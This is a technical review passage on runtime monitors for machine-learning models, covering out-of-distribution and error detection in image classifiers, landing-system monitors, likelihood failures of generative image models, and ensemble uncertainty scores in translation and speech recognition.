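For five of the six monitors, the comparison used the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on the test, which a developer could not know in advance. Dang and colleagues later found that thresholds for error detection worked best when they were set using data that included examples of the threat the monitor would face. Without such examples, ordinary data alone did at least as well as ordinary data mixed with other threats.

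What a monitor is meant to detect also affects which data it should learn from. The CIFAR-10 ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. An OOD detector should treat those images as normal, but an error detector should not. When Guérin and colleagues excluded misclassified training images from the data used to build a simple version of Outside-the-Box, its average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and its precision stayed at about 0.68.

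### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues doubt that a detector built on an ordinary classifier could come close to perfect, because a classifier only has to learn what separates its own classes. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The training had not required the network to represent the difference between dogs and cats. Feature distance measures how unusual a network's representation of an image is, and an image from an unfamiliar class can have a typical representation.

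A better distance measure would solve only part of the problem. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet photographs and foreign images, and used its performance to estimate the best any feature-based detector could do. On a difficult set of new classes, the classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, even with features from the largest network they tried, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. A nonlinear classifier might close some of this gap. Real detectors did worse because they can't identify which features matter. Using only the most informative combinations of features improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than ten points on average, but finding these combinations required the foreign images. The best combinations for one foreign collection also made detection worse on others.

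Scores based on label uncertainty fail in a different way, because a network can label an unfamiliar image confidently. A network trained to distinguish cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Li and colleagues also tested 14 ImageNet models on three collections of unfamiliar images. When images were scored by confidence in the top label, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the models accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average. The figure ranged from 45% for the largest network to 83% for a small one, so scale helped but did not remove the problem.

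If an accepted image shows a new class, the monitor has failed at both OOD detection and error detection. With other inputs, a monitor can fail at OOD detection without failing at error detection. Li and colleagues tested a version of the language model BART that labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. At the same threshold, a monitor using any of the uncertainty scores accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from an unfamiliar collection based on image captions. This is very poor OOD detection, but the caption pairs have the same three possible labels, so the model may have labelled many of the accepted pairs correctly.

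### Three attempted remedies

One proposed remedy is to measure disagreement between models instead of uncertainty about labels. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement fades as familiar data accumulate, because each new example rules out some of the model settings that fit the earlier data. In their experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection eventually became nearly as poor as with a single best-fitting model.

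That experiment varied only the last layer of a network. The argument also assumes that familiar data determine what a network does with unfamiliar images. Large networks can usually fit the same photographs in many ways, so the members of a deep ensemble might still disagree about unfamiliar images after training on a lot of data.

Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network on a chosen set of outliers, with an extra loss term that penalises it unless it gives every label equal probability on them. When Li and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 network, detection improved on most collections of new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which differ greatly from natural photographs. However, the network's accuracy fell by more than 10% on shifted images of the classes it had learned.

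Developers can also add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. They conclude that a detector should estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution, which even generative models of the training data do not estimate.

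### The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs

OOD detection has the practical advantage that it needs no labelled errors. A developer can set a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary data, then test the detector on any dataset known to come from a different source, without checking any of the model's answers. The same test data can be used for every model trained on the same dataset.

Guérin and colleagues reply that labelled image datasets already exist, so errors are easy to count. They add that most OOD methods can detect errors without modification, because the two tasks differ mainly in how researchers evaluate the result. This is a good answer for CIFAR-10, but it is less convincing for a hospital with unlabelled scans, or for a company whose model writes long answers that only an expert can check.

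Errors are also often more common on unfamiliar inputs. In the 2019 benchmark of deep ensembles, every method became less accurate as the data shifted. Dang and colleagues accept model scope as the right standard for a monitor but still consider it crucial to test monitors outside the training distribution, because misclassifications are more likely there.

### Monitoring a landing aircraft

Recent work on aircraft landing systems shows what each kind of monitor contributes. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small network to find the runway in synthetic images of a landing approach. The team, which includes Guérin, combined three monitors:

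- an operating-conditions monitor, which checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the specified approach path;
- an OOD monitor, which checks the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges against the training images;
- a model-scope monitor, which compares the network's internal features with those from its correct detections in training.

The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. With all three monitors running, 10.5% of all the images passed with an error, but the monitors also rejected correct outputs on 31.1% of all the images.

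| Monitor | Images rejected | Error rate among rejected images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | n/a | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

The images the OOD monitor rejected were hardly more likely to contain an error than the average image, so rejecting the same number at random would have worked almost as well. The model-scope monitor was more selective, but most of its rejections were still false alarms. All three monitors together rejected nearly four times as many images as the model-scope monitor alone, but the error rate among accepted images was only slightly lower.

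The OOD monitor was much more useful on images the team corrupted with blur, fog, noise or extra brightness. With a medium increase in brightness, the network made errors on 45.1% of images. The OOD monitor caught errors on 44.6% of all images, while the model-scope monitor caught them on only 12.8%. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and using the model-scope monitor on the rest.

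The OOD monitor achieved this by rejecting 98% of the brightened images, including most of those the network had handled correctly. In all six conditions where it let no errors through, it rejected every image or almost every one, which in effect switched the system off. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. The monitor was also unreliable for some kinds of damage. Under a medium level of frosted blur, the network made errors on 38.6% of images, and the monitor missed about five-sixths of those errors.

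Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use the term "out of model scope" differently. Their network estimates the positions of a runway's corners, and an image is out of scope if the network's internal activity lacks the features it relies on to do this. They broke that activity down into 512 recurring patterns. A simple classifier using 34 of these patterns distinguished images that contained a runway from images cropped to exclude its corners, with an AUROC of 0.96.

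An image without the runway's corners has no correct answer, so this test resembles the one with new classes. The experiment did not test whether the monitor would flag an image in which the runway was visible but the network had misplaced its corners. Valentin and colleagues note that misplacing a corner by more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

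### Scope without labels

A perfect detector would also miss a generative model's errors on familiar inputs. Unlike a classifier given a new class, though, a generator can be right about an unfamiliar subject, so the detector's flags would not always mark errors. The argument about missing features is weaker for generators, because training a language model to predict text on a huge range of subjects should teach it many more distinctions than a network learns from sorting images into three classes. Outlier exposure has no direct equivalent. Equal probabilities for all labels are a recognisable sign of doubt in a classifier, but a language model that gave all tokens equal probabilities would produce gibberish, so its developers would have to train it to decline instead.

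The definition of scope needs two changes. A prompt can have many acceptable outputs, so a set $A(x)$ of acceptable outputs has to replace the single correct label $\Omega(x)$. And a model that samples its outputs can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so each prompt has a probability of success and is not simply inside or outside the scope:

$$r(x) = P\big(y \in A(x) \mid x\big).$$

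If $r(x)$ is 0.7 for some prompt, about three in ten answers to it will be wrong. A monitor that uses only the prompt has to accept all ten or reject all ten, however well it estimates $r(x)$. To separate the correct answers from the wrong ones, it must examine the answers or the computation that produced them.

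## Image models that rate foreign images above their training data

Unlike a classifier, a generative model has to learn the whole distribution of its training images, and many generative models can compute the probability density they assign to any image. A simple way to detect unfamiliar images is therefore to train a generative model on familiar ones and reject any new image whose density is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace this idea to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop on validating neural networks. When they tested it on modern image models, they found that a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher densities to images of house numbers than to its own training images.

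### The experiment

Most of the tests used Glow, a kind of model called a normalizing flow. A flow is a reversible function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a list of equally many numbers, $z = f(x)$. Training adjusts $f$ so that the lists for training images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. To generate an image, one draws a new list from the Gaussian and runs $f$ backwards. The density of an image is

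$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is the Gaussian density of the list. The second, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches space around the image. Flows compute the image's density exactly, so a surprising result can't be due to approximation error.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They computed densities for new images from the same collections and for foreign images of the same size. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image (3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels). A lower figure means a higher density.

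| Training data | Images tested | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain mid-grey image | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, new images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

The gap between house numbers and new CIFAR-10 photographs is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigns a typical house number a density around $10^{994}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole range of values for house numbers was shifted towards higher densities, so a few odd images could not have caused the gap.

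The effect also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and in a variational autoencoder, which builds images from a compressed code. A Glow trained on celebrity faces assigned higher densities to house numbers than to faces, and one trained on ImageNet assigned higher densities to both house numbers and CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet images. But a Glow trained on house numbers assigned lower densities to CIFAR-10 photographs, as the detector requires.

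Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, since the images of house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout.

### Simple images are easy to predict

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term caused the higher density. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10, as it should be, but a higher volume term outweighed this difference. They then built a version of Glow with the same volume term for every image, and house numbers still had the higher density.

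For this version they could estimate the gap on paper. They approximated the log density near the average image and assumed that both collections have the same average, which is roughly true. The expected difference is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR-10}}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right).$$

The three numbers are how much CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over the pixels. The $\alpha$ terms depend on the network's weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian. Squares can't be negative, so the formula gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever weights the network learns. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same average and less spread. The difference in spread also explains why the effect disappears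 when the model is trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. As a check, they moved the pixel values of both collections towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, and the likelihoods rose.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, attributed the high likelihoods of foreign images to the images' complexity rather than their variance. They measured complexity by the size of an image file after lossless compression, which shrinks a file by exploiting its regularities. Among images from 12 collections, compressed size and likelihood had a correlation of −0.9 or stronger for models trained on CIFAR-10. When they used a Glow's likelihood to detect house numbers, the AUROC was 0.083. Compressed size alone, with larger files counted as more foreign, gave nearly the same result, 0.077.

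Serrà and colleagues also simplified images of random noise by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose as the blocks grew. Averaging reduces variance as well as complexity, so this experiment does not distinguish the two explanations. A better test is their collection of single-colour images, with the colour chosen at random for each image. These images have a variance of about 85 per channel on the scale of the formula above, compared with 59 to 68 for CIFAR-10. The formula therefore predicts a lower density for them, but they had the highest average likelihood of all 12 collections. The formula strictly applies only to the simplified Glow, but it also ignores the correlations between neighbouring pixels that make a plain image predictable.

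Images of house numbers are predictable in the same way, because they have smooth backgrounds and few details. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model trained on house numbers needed 2.057 bits per dimension to encode new ones. Their Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 2.389, so it predicted house numbers nearly as well even though its training data contained none.

### Why the digits never appear

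A model trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher density to house numbers than to cats and lorries, yet it never generates house numbers. This is possible because the probability of drawing a sample from a region is the density there multiplied by the region's volume. In thousands of dimensions, a high-density region can have so little volume that the model almost never samples from it.

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, where every value is zero, but almost all its samples lie about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55, from the centre. Although the density at that distance is lower by a factor of $e^{1536}$, the much larger volume there makes up for it. If each list of values were an image and the centre were plain grey, the grey image would have the highest density and would never be sampled in practice.

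Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that images of house numbers similarly have high densities but lie outside the model's typical set. In information theory, the typical set contains the outcomes whose value of $-\log p$ is close to the average, which is the entropy. Nearly all samples come from this set, but the densest points may lie outside it. On this view, a detector should reject images with unusually high densities as well as those with unusually low ones.

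*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses local intrinsic dimension to explain how a region of house numbers could have so little volume. Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways an image can vary while staying on the surface around which similar images cluster. Photographs of animals can vary in more ways than simple digits can.

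Suppose that a model in three dimensions puts 99.9% of its probability on a thin sheet and 0.1% on a thread far away. The sheet is one unit wide in two directions and 0.0001 thick. The thread is one unit long and 0.0001 thick in both other directions, so its volume is 10,000 times smaller. Its density is then about ten times the sheet's, although only one sample in a thousand comes from it. Volumes can differ far more in higher dimensions. Halving the width of a region in each of 3,072 directions divides its volume by about $10^{925}$, so even with a density ratio of $10^{994}$, a model can have a negligible chance of generating a house number.

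The same reasoning explains why the effect occurs in only one direction. If the foreign images were more complex than the training images, they would occupy a larger volume, and a model that assigned high density throughout that volume would generate them.

Kamkari and colleagues tested the explanation on flows and on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. For a flow, they estimated the intrinsic dimension at an image by counting the directions in which a small change to $z$ noticeably changes the image. With a flow trained on FashionMNIST, digits had higher likelihoods than clothing but lower intrinsic dimensions, and the two measures together clearly separated digits from clothing. The flow even assigned higher likelihoods to the digits than to the clothing images it generated.

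Volume explains how the model can assign high density to house numbers without generating them, but not why house numbers in particular get high density. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on earlier findings that flows focus on fine local detail and on correlations between neighbouring pixels, which foreign images may share. They suspect that other generative models behave similarly.

### Is the density wrong?

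The typical-set explanation allows the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 to have a high density at images of house numbers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) find this implausible in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They would not expect to draw a house number from that distribution even with infinitely many samples. If they are right, the true density at these images is zero, and any model that assigns them a positive density is wrong. They admit that no one can test this assumption.

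A small error in the model could cause this. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, all equally probable, and 10,000 foreign ones that should have probability zero. A model takes 1% of the probability away from the familiar images and spreads it evenly over the foreign ones. Each foreign image now has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each familiar one only $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$, so a likelihood detector ranks every foreign image above every familiar one. But 99% of the model's samples are still familiar images, and its average log-likelihood on familiar images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With 100 foreign images, the misplaced share could be as small as 0.01%. A developer who looked at samples, or at the likelihood of new familiar images, would be unlikely to notice the error.

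Zhang and colleagues also consider the typical set an arbitrary boundary. If each bit in a long sequence independently has a 75% chance of being 1, the most probable sequence is all ones. The typical set excludes it because typical sequences contain about three-quarters ones. But replacing any typical sequence with the all-ones sequence would produce a set that is just as small and slightly more probable, and that classifies an ordinary sequence as foreign. Small size and high probability are therefore not enough to justify excluding the all-ones sequence.

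Kamkari and colleagues object to the explanation that the model fits poorly, because likelihood fails to separate foreign images even from the model's own samples. The disagreement seems narrow, since the example with a million images needs only a tiny error, and they accept that a model can depart from the true distribution on a region of very small volume. Both explanations imply that a model can generate excellent images and still be very bad at detecting foreign ones, because detection depends on regions that hardly affect generation.

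Zhang and colleagues also prove that no score can work against every possible foreign distribution, even if it uses the exact density of the familiar data. For example, points from a two-dimensional Gaussian can each be moved around a circle about the centre until they reach a fixed diagonal line. A person would notice at once that the new points all lie on a line, but each has the same density as before, so a density detector could do no better than guess. Any claim about a detector therefore has to specify the foreign data it is meant to find.

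### What the density leaves out

Li and colleagues make this point with Bayes' rule. The odds that an input $x$ is foreign are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \times \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})},$$

where ID stands for in-distribution. The last factor is the odds before anyone has seen the input. A generative model of familiar data estimates only $p(x \mid \text{ID})$, the denominator of the middle factor. An input can be rare among familiar data and still rarer among foreign data.

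In one example, familiar data are single numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign data are numbers from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The values −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar distribution, about 0.054, so even the exact familiar density cannot distinguish them. The ratio of the foreign density to the familiar one, $e^{2x-2}$, can. If foreign and familiar inputs are equally common, the odds are about 7 to 1 that an input of 2 is foreign and about 400 to 1 that an input of −2 is familiar.

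Its AUROC can be worked out. Let $X$ be a familiar number and $Y$ a foreign one. The density ranks them correctly when $Y$ is further from zero than $X$, which happens when $Y-X$ and $Y+X$ have the same sign. These are independent Gaussians with mean 2 and variance 2, and each is positive with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.921$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The AUROC is therefore

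$$\Phi(\sqrt{2})^2 + \left(1-\Phi(\sqrt{2})\right)^2 \approx 0.855.$$

Suppose a model badly misplaces the mean of the familiar data, far to the left of zero. Its density falls as $x$ increases, so it ranks larger numbers as more foreign, as the true odds do. The AUROC approaches $\Phi(\sqrt{2})$, or 0.921, as the mean moves further left. That limit is the best any score could achieve on this pair, even though the model describes the familiar data terribly. If the foreign numbers had mean −2 instead, the model would be as bad a detector as it is a good one here.

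Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real data. They modeled the features of an ImageNet classifier with one Gaussian per class. Detection improved steadily as they moved from the measured covariances toward a trivial one, even though this made the Gaussians fit the familiar features less well. They also trained flows of several sizes on faces, and those that fitted faces better did not consistently detect CIFAR-10 photographs better. The Diffusion Transformer, a newer model, also failed to detect foreign images when its training loss served as the score.

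Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution, generated 40,000 images from it and briefly trained a second Glow on them. The second model fit worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but detected photographs of faces slightly better (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96).

The true density of the familiar data is positive at the foreign inputs in both the Gaussian example and this test. If it were zero there, as Zhang and colleagues believe it is for house numbers and CIFAR-10, the exact density would detect every foreign input. So although the example shows that improving a model's fit need not improve its detection, it does not prove that density is the wrong quantity for images.

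Density also depends on the scale of measurement, a weakness the ratio avoids. Storing brightness on a logarithmic scale, for example, would change the densities of dark and bright images by different factors and could reverse their order. For any one image, both densities in the ratio would change by the same factor, so the ratio would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues reply that a density of zero remains zero on any scale, so this problem affects only foreign inputs that the familiar distribution could have produced.

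### Proposed repairs

Serrà and colleagues subtract an image's complexity from its score:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image and $L(x)$ is its compressed size in bits, also divided by $d$. In Bayes' rule, the compressor serves as a rough model of all possible images and supplies the missing density for foreign images. An image of a house number has a high density, but it also compresses well, so it no longer looks familiar.

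For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this correction raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. It worked less well for images that resemble CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with an improved PixelCNN. Even the 0.736 overstates performance, because the comparison was with training images, and new CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 0.618 when they should have had 0.5. The AUROC also depended on the compressor. On house numbers, it was 0.787 with PNG and 0.974 with JPEG2000.

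The typicality test from 2019 compares the average of $-\log p$ over a batch of $M$ images with the model's entropy $H$, which it estimates from the training images. It flags the batch if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right| > \epsilon.$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ comes from batches of familiar images held out from training. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while flagging about 1% of familiar batches. But even with 150 images per batch, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches. For a Glow trained on faces, photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 came closer to the training faces' average likelihood than new faces did, so no threshold could have worked.

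The test also needs a batch of images from a single source, so it is unsuitable for judging one user's image. Serrà and colleagues tried a version for single images, scoring each by how far its log-likelihood was from the average. With Glow, the AUROC was 0.845 on house numbers and 0.458 on faces.

Kamkari and colleagues use two thresholds to flag an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its intrinsic dimension is low. They compared this detector with other fixes on the same flows, including one that divides the likelihood by the likelihood from a second model trained on distorted images. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of collections.

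| Score | CIFAR-10 model, house numbers | CIFAR-10 model, faces | SVHN model, CIFAR-10 | SVHN model, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Ratio to a second model | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Likelihood and dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

The last two columns show cases where plain likelihood already works, which researchers often omit. The complexity correction and the ratio both did worse than likelihood there, so a developer who adopted either to fix one failure would introduce another. The two-threshold method avoided this but was only moderately good at detecting faces with the CIFAR-10 model. Its figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, and finding that pair requires foreign images.

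Another proposal penalises images on which several generative models disagree about the likelihood. Serrà and colleagues list its reported AUROC as 1.000 on images of house numbers, but Nalisnick and colleagues, in their study of typicality, could not reproduce its performance.

Developers can instead train a model to assign low densities to chosen foreign images. Zhang and colleagues did this with a PixelCNN and found that its likelihoods on familiar images could remain high. Such networks can therefore rate both kinds of image correctly, although ordinary training does not produce this result. But the method needs examples of the foreign images, as outlier exposure does for classifiers.

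### Likelihood and the quality of samples

A generator that assigns high likelihood to new images that resemble its training data may still produce bad pictures. Nalisnick and colleagues credit Theis, van den Oord and Bethge with showing in 2016 that high likelihood is neither sufficient nor necessary for good-looking samples.

To see why it is not sufficient, take a good image model $p$ and a source of random noise $q$, and build a generator that uses $p$ 1% of the time and $q$ the other 99%. Its density at any image is

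$$0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x) \geq 0.01\,p(x),$$

so its log-likelihood is lower than that of the good model by at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 has a negative log-likelihood of about 7,400 nats per new image. Mixing it with noise in this way would raise its score from 3.464 bits per dimension to at most 3.466. For comparison, the original, larger Glow scored 3.35. By this measure the mixture would look almost identical to the good model, though 99 of every 100 pictures it produced would be noise.

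A model can also produce good images without assigning high likelihood to new ones. A program that stores the training photographs and returns one at random produces realistic pictures, but it assigns every new photograph a probability of zero, so its average log-likelihood on new data is minus infinity.

These examples concern the average likelihood of a whole model. Using likelihood to choose among a model's individual outputs is a problem because simple images tend to score higher. The CIFAR-10 Glow gave a plain grey square a far higher density than any typical photograph, so keeping only its most probable pictures would tend to favour the emptiest ones. This is also a reason for caution when using likelihood to judge the quality of generated molecules, or perplexity to judge text.

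## Ensembles in translation and speech recognition

Image models can assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, and translation models can fail in a similar way. When Malinin and Gales gave German sentences to an English-to-German ensemble, its confidence in its output was usually higher than for ordinary English news. They tested the same ensemble scores on two tasks, detecting poor outputs and detecting unfamiliar inputs. In translation, the scores that were best at detecting poor outputs could fail badly at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

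The systems predate today's large language models, so the figures are historical. The comparison is still useful because it applies the same ensembles and families of scores to both tasks.

### Scoring a whole sentence

Malinin and Gales estimated entropy from a few candidate sentences because there are too many possible sentences to sum over. They found the candidates with beam search, the usual way of producing a translation, which builds sentences token by token and keeps only the most probable partial ones. They kept five candidates for translation and twenty for speech. The system runs this search anyway, so the estimates add almost no computation.

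For a candidate $y$ with $L$ tokens, they estimated total uncertainty in two ways:

$$-\frac{1}{L}\ln \bar{P}(y \mid x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} H\big[\bar{P}(\,\cdot \mid y_1,\ldots,y_{l-1},x)\big].$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the ensemble's averaged probability. The left-hand score uses only the tokens in the output and equals the logarithm of the output's perplexity. The right-hand score also uses the tokens the system could have chosen but did not.

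Suppose the system gives its chosen word a probability of 0.6. If one other word has the remaining 0.4, the left-hand score for the chosen word is 0.51 and the entropy is 0.67. If forty synonyms share the 0.4 equally, the score is still 0.51 but the entropy rises to 2.15. The chosen word is equally probable in both cases, so the extra entropy is weak evidence that it is wrong.

Knowledge uncertainty is harder to estimate. Mutual information, the usual measure of disagreement, requires outputs from each member separately. Malinin and Gales therefore introduced reverse mutual information, which needs only outputs from the combined ensemble:

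$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \bar{P}}\left[\ln\frac{\bar{P}(y \mid x)}{P_m(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Reverse mutual information is zero when all members agree, and it grows quickly when one member assigns a very low probability to the ensemble's output. If nine members give a token probability 0.99, a tenth gives it 0.01, and only one other token is possible, the mutual information is 0.29 and the reverse mutual information is 0.52. Malinin and Gales also divided this score by the length of the output, because long sentences would otherwise look more uncertain.

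### The test data and the rejection ratio

Malinin and Gales trained three deep ensembles: ten models for English-to-German translation, ten for English-to-French translation, and six for speech recognition. They trained the speech models on 960 hours of audiobooks from the LibriSpeech collection.

The test set for error detection in translation was newstest14, which contains 3,003 news sentences. For speech recognition, the test sets were LibriSpeech's test-clean, its harder test-other, and AMI, a collection of recorded meetings.

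The out-of-distribution inputs for translation were transcripts of audiobooks, news sentences with their tokens shuffled, and French and German versions of the news sentences. For speech recognition, they were test-other, AMI and recordings of French speech.

The prediction rejection ratio measures how well an uncertainty score ranks outputs by error. An evaluator replaces the system's outputs with correct ones, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the remaining error. The ratio divides the improvement over random order by the largest possible improvement. It is 100% for a perfect order, 0% for an uninformative one, and negative if good outputs tend to have higher uncertainty than bad ones.

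If one of five transcripts is wrong and it has the highest uncertainty, the ratio is 100%. The ratio falls to 50% if the wrong transcript ranks second and to 0% if it ranks third. When every output is either right or wrong, the ratio equals twice the AUROC minus one. Translation quality is a matter of degree, so this conversion is only a rough guide for translation.

### Two tasks, two rankings

The first table gives the prediction rejection ratio for errors.

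| Outputs tested | Total uncertainty, chosen tokens | Total uncertainty, all tokens | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 45.8% | 28.1% | 28.9% |
| English to French, news | 39.0% | 25.9% | 32.4% |
| Speech, test-clean | 65.9% | 61.2% | 61.0% |
| Speech, test-other | 71.7% | 68.8% | 64.8% |
| Speech, AMI meetings | 66.8% | 57.2% | 63.5% |

The second gives the AUROC for foreign inputs, with the English-to-German ensemble in the translation rows.

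| Foreign inputs | Total uncertainty, chosen tokens | Total uncertainty, all tokens | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, audiobook transcripts | 0.741 | 0.660 | 0.750 |
| Translation, shuffled English | 0.827 | 0.829 | 0.965 |
| Translation, French | 0.217 | 0.271 | 0.796 |
| Translation, German | 0.349 | 0.408 | 0.892 |
| Speech, test-other | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.761 |
| Speech, AMI meetings | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.974 |
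| Speech, French | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

For detecting errors in English-to-German translation, the total uncertainty of the chosen tokens scored 45.8%, while the best measure of disagreement scored 28.9%. For detecting German inputs, every version of total uncertainty did worse than chance, with AUROCs from 0.29 to 0.41, while reverse mutual information reached 0.89.

This is partly because the two tasks need different information. A sentence can be hard to translate because it is ambiguous, and all the ensemble's members may then make uncertain predictions. This shared uncertainty helps to predict a poor translation, but a measure of disagreement between members excludes it. It is mostly unhelpful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, because ordinary sentences also produce plenty of it.

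The best settings for detecting errors and foreign inputs also conflicted. The error figures use only the top candidate, since the others are little help in judging whether it is good, while the figures for foreign inputs use the full beam. For translation, a temperature of 10 also gave the less probable candidates more weight, which improved the detection of foreign sentences but severely damaged error detection. The difference in settings doesn't account for the reversal, though, because with only the top candidate, reverse mutual information still had an AUROC of 0.76 on German inputs, and total uncertainty had at most 0.40.

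### Copied sentences

Malinin and Gales found that the ensemble often copied French and German inputs word for word, with high confidence. Once a model has started to copy, the next token is easy to predict because it is already in the input. Total uncertainty was therefore lower for these inputs than for English sentences, which the system had to translate.

They checked this explanation by supplying the outputs and measuring the ensemble's uncertainty about them. When the input was a German sentence and the output was its English translation, which rules out copying, total uncertainty detected the foreign pairs almost perfectly (AUROC of 0.98 or more). When the same German sentence was both input and output, the AUROC fell to between 0.11 and 0.22.

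When an English-to-German system copies a German sentence, the output is German text with the right meaning, so low uncertainty is arguably justified even though the input is not English. A copied French sentence is useless to someone who wanted German, yet total uncertainty detected French inputs less well than German ones. The English-to-French ensemble had the reverse problem. With five candidates, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.57 on French inputs but 0.13 to 0.15 on German ones, which are useless when copied. Reverse mutual information reached only 0.68 on those German inputs, against 0.95 on French. Malinin and Gales suggest that the tendency to copy may be so strong in an unfamiliar language that it also suppresses disagreement between the ensemble's members.

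A model can also copy a familiar input instead of translating it. In another test, the ensembles were given ordinary English news, with the same English text supplied as the output. The English-to-French ensemble tended to be more certain of these copies than of correct French translations, and total uncertainty detected the copies with an AUROC of about 0.40. The better version of reverse mutual information reached 0.87. Measures of disagreement can therefore detect some confident errors that total uncertainty misses, even though they did worse on translation errors in general.

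A likely reason is that members don't all copy every token with equal confidence, and reverse mutual information is sensitive to a single member that disagrees. Removing the division by length raised the AUROC of reverse mutual information on French inputs from 0.80 to 0.88, which fits this explanation, although it made results worse in almost every other test. Malinin and Gales suggest that a longer sentence is more likely to contain a token that the system fails to copy, where disagreement rises sharply. Averaging over the sentence makes that rise harder to detect.

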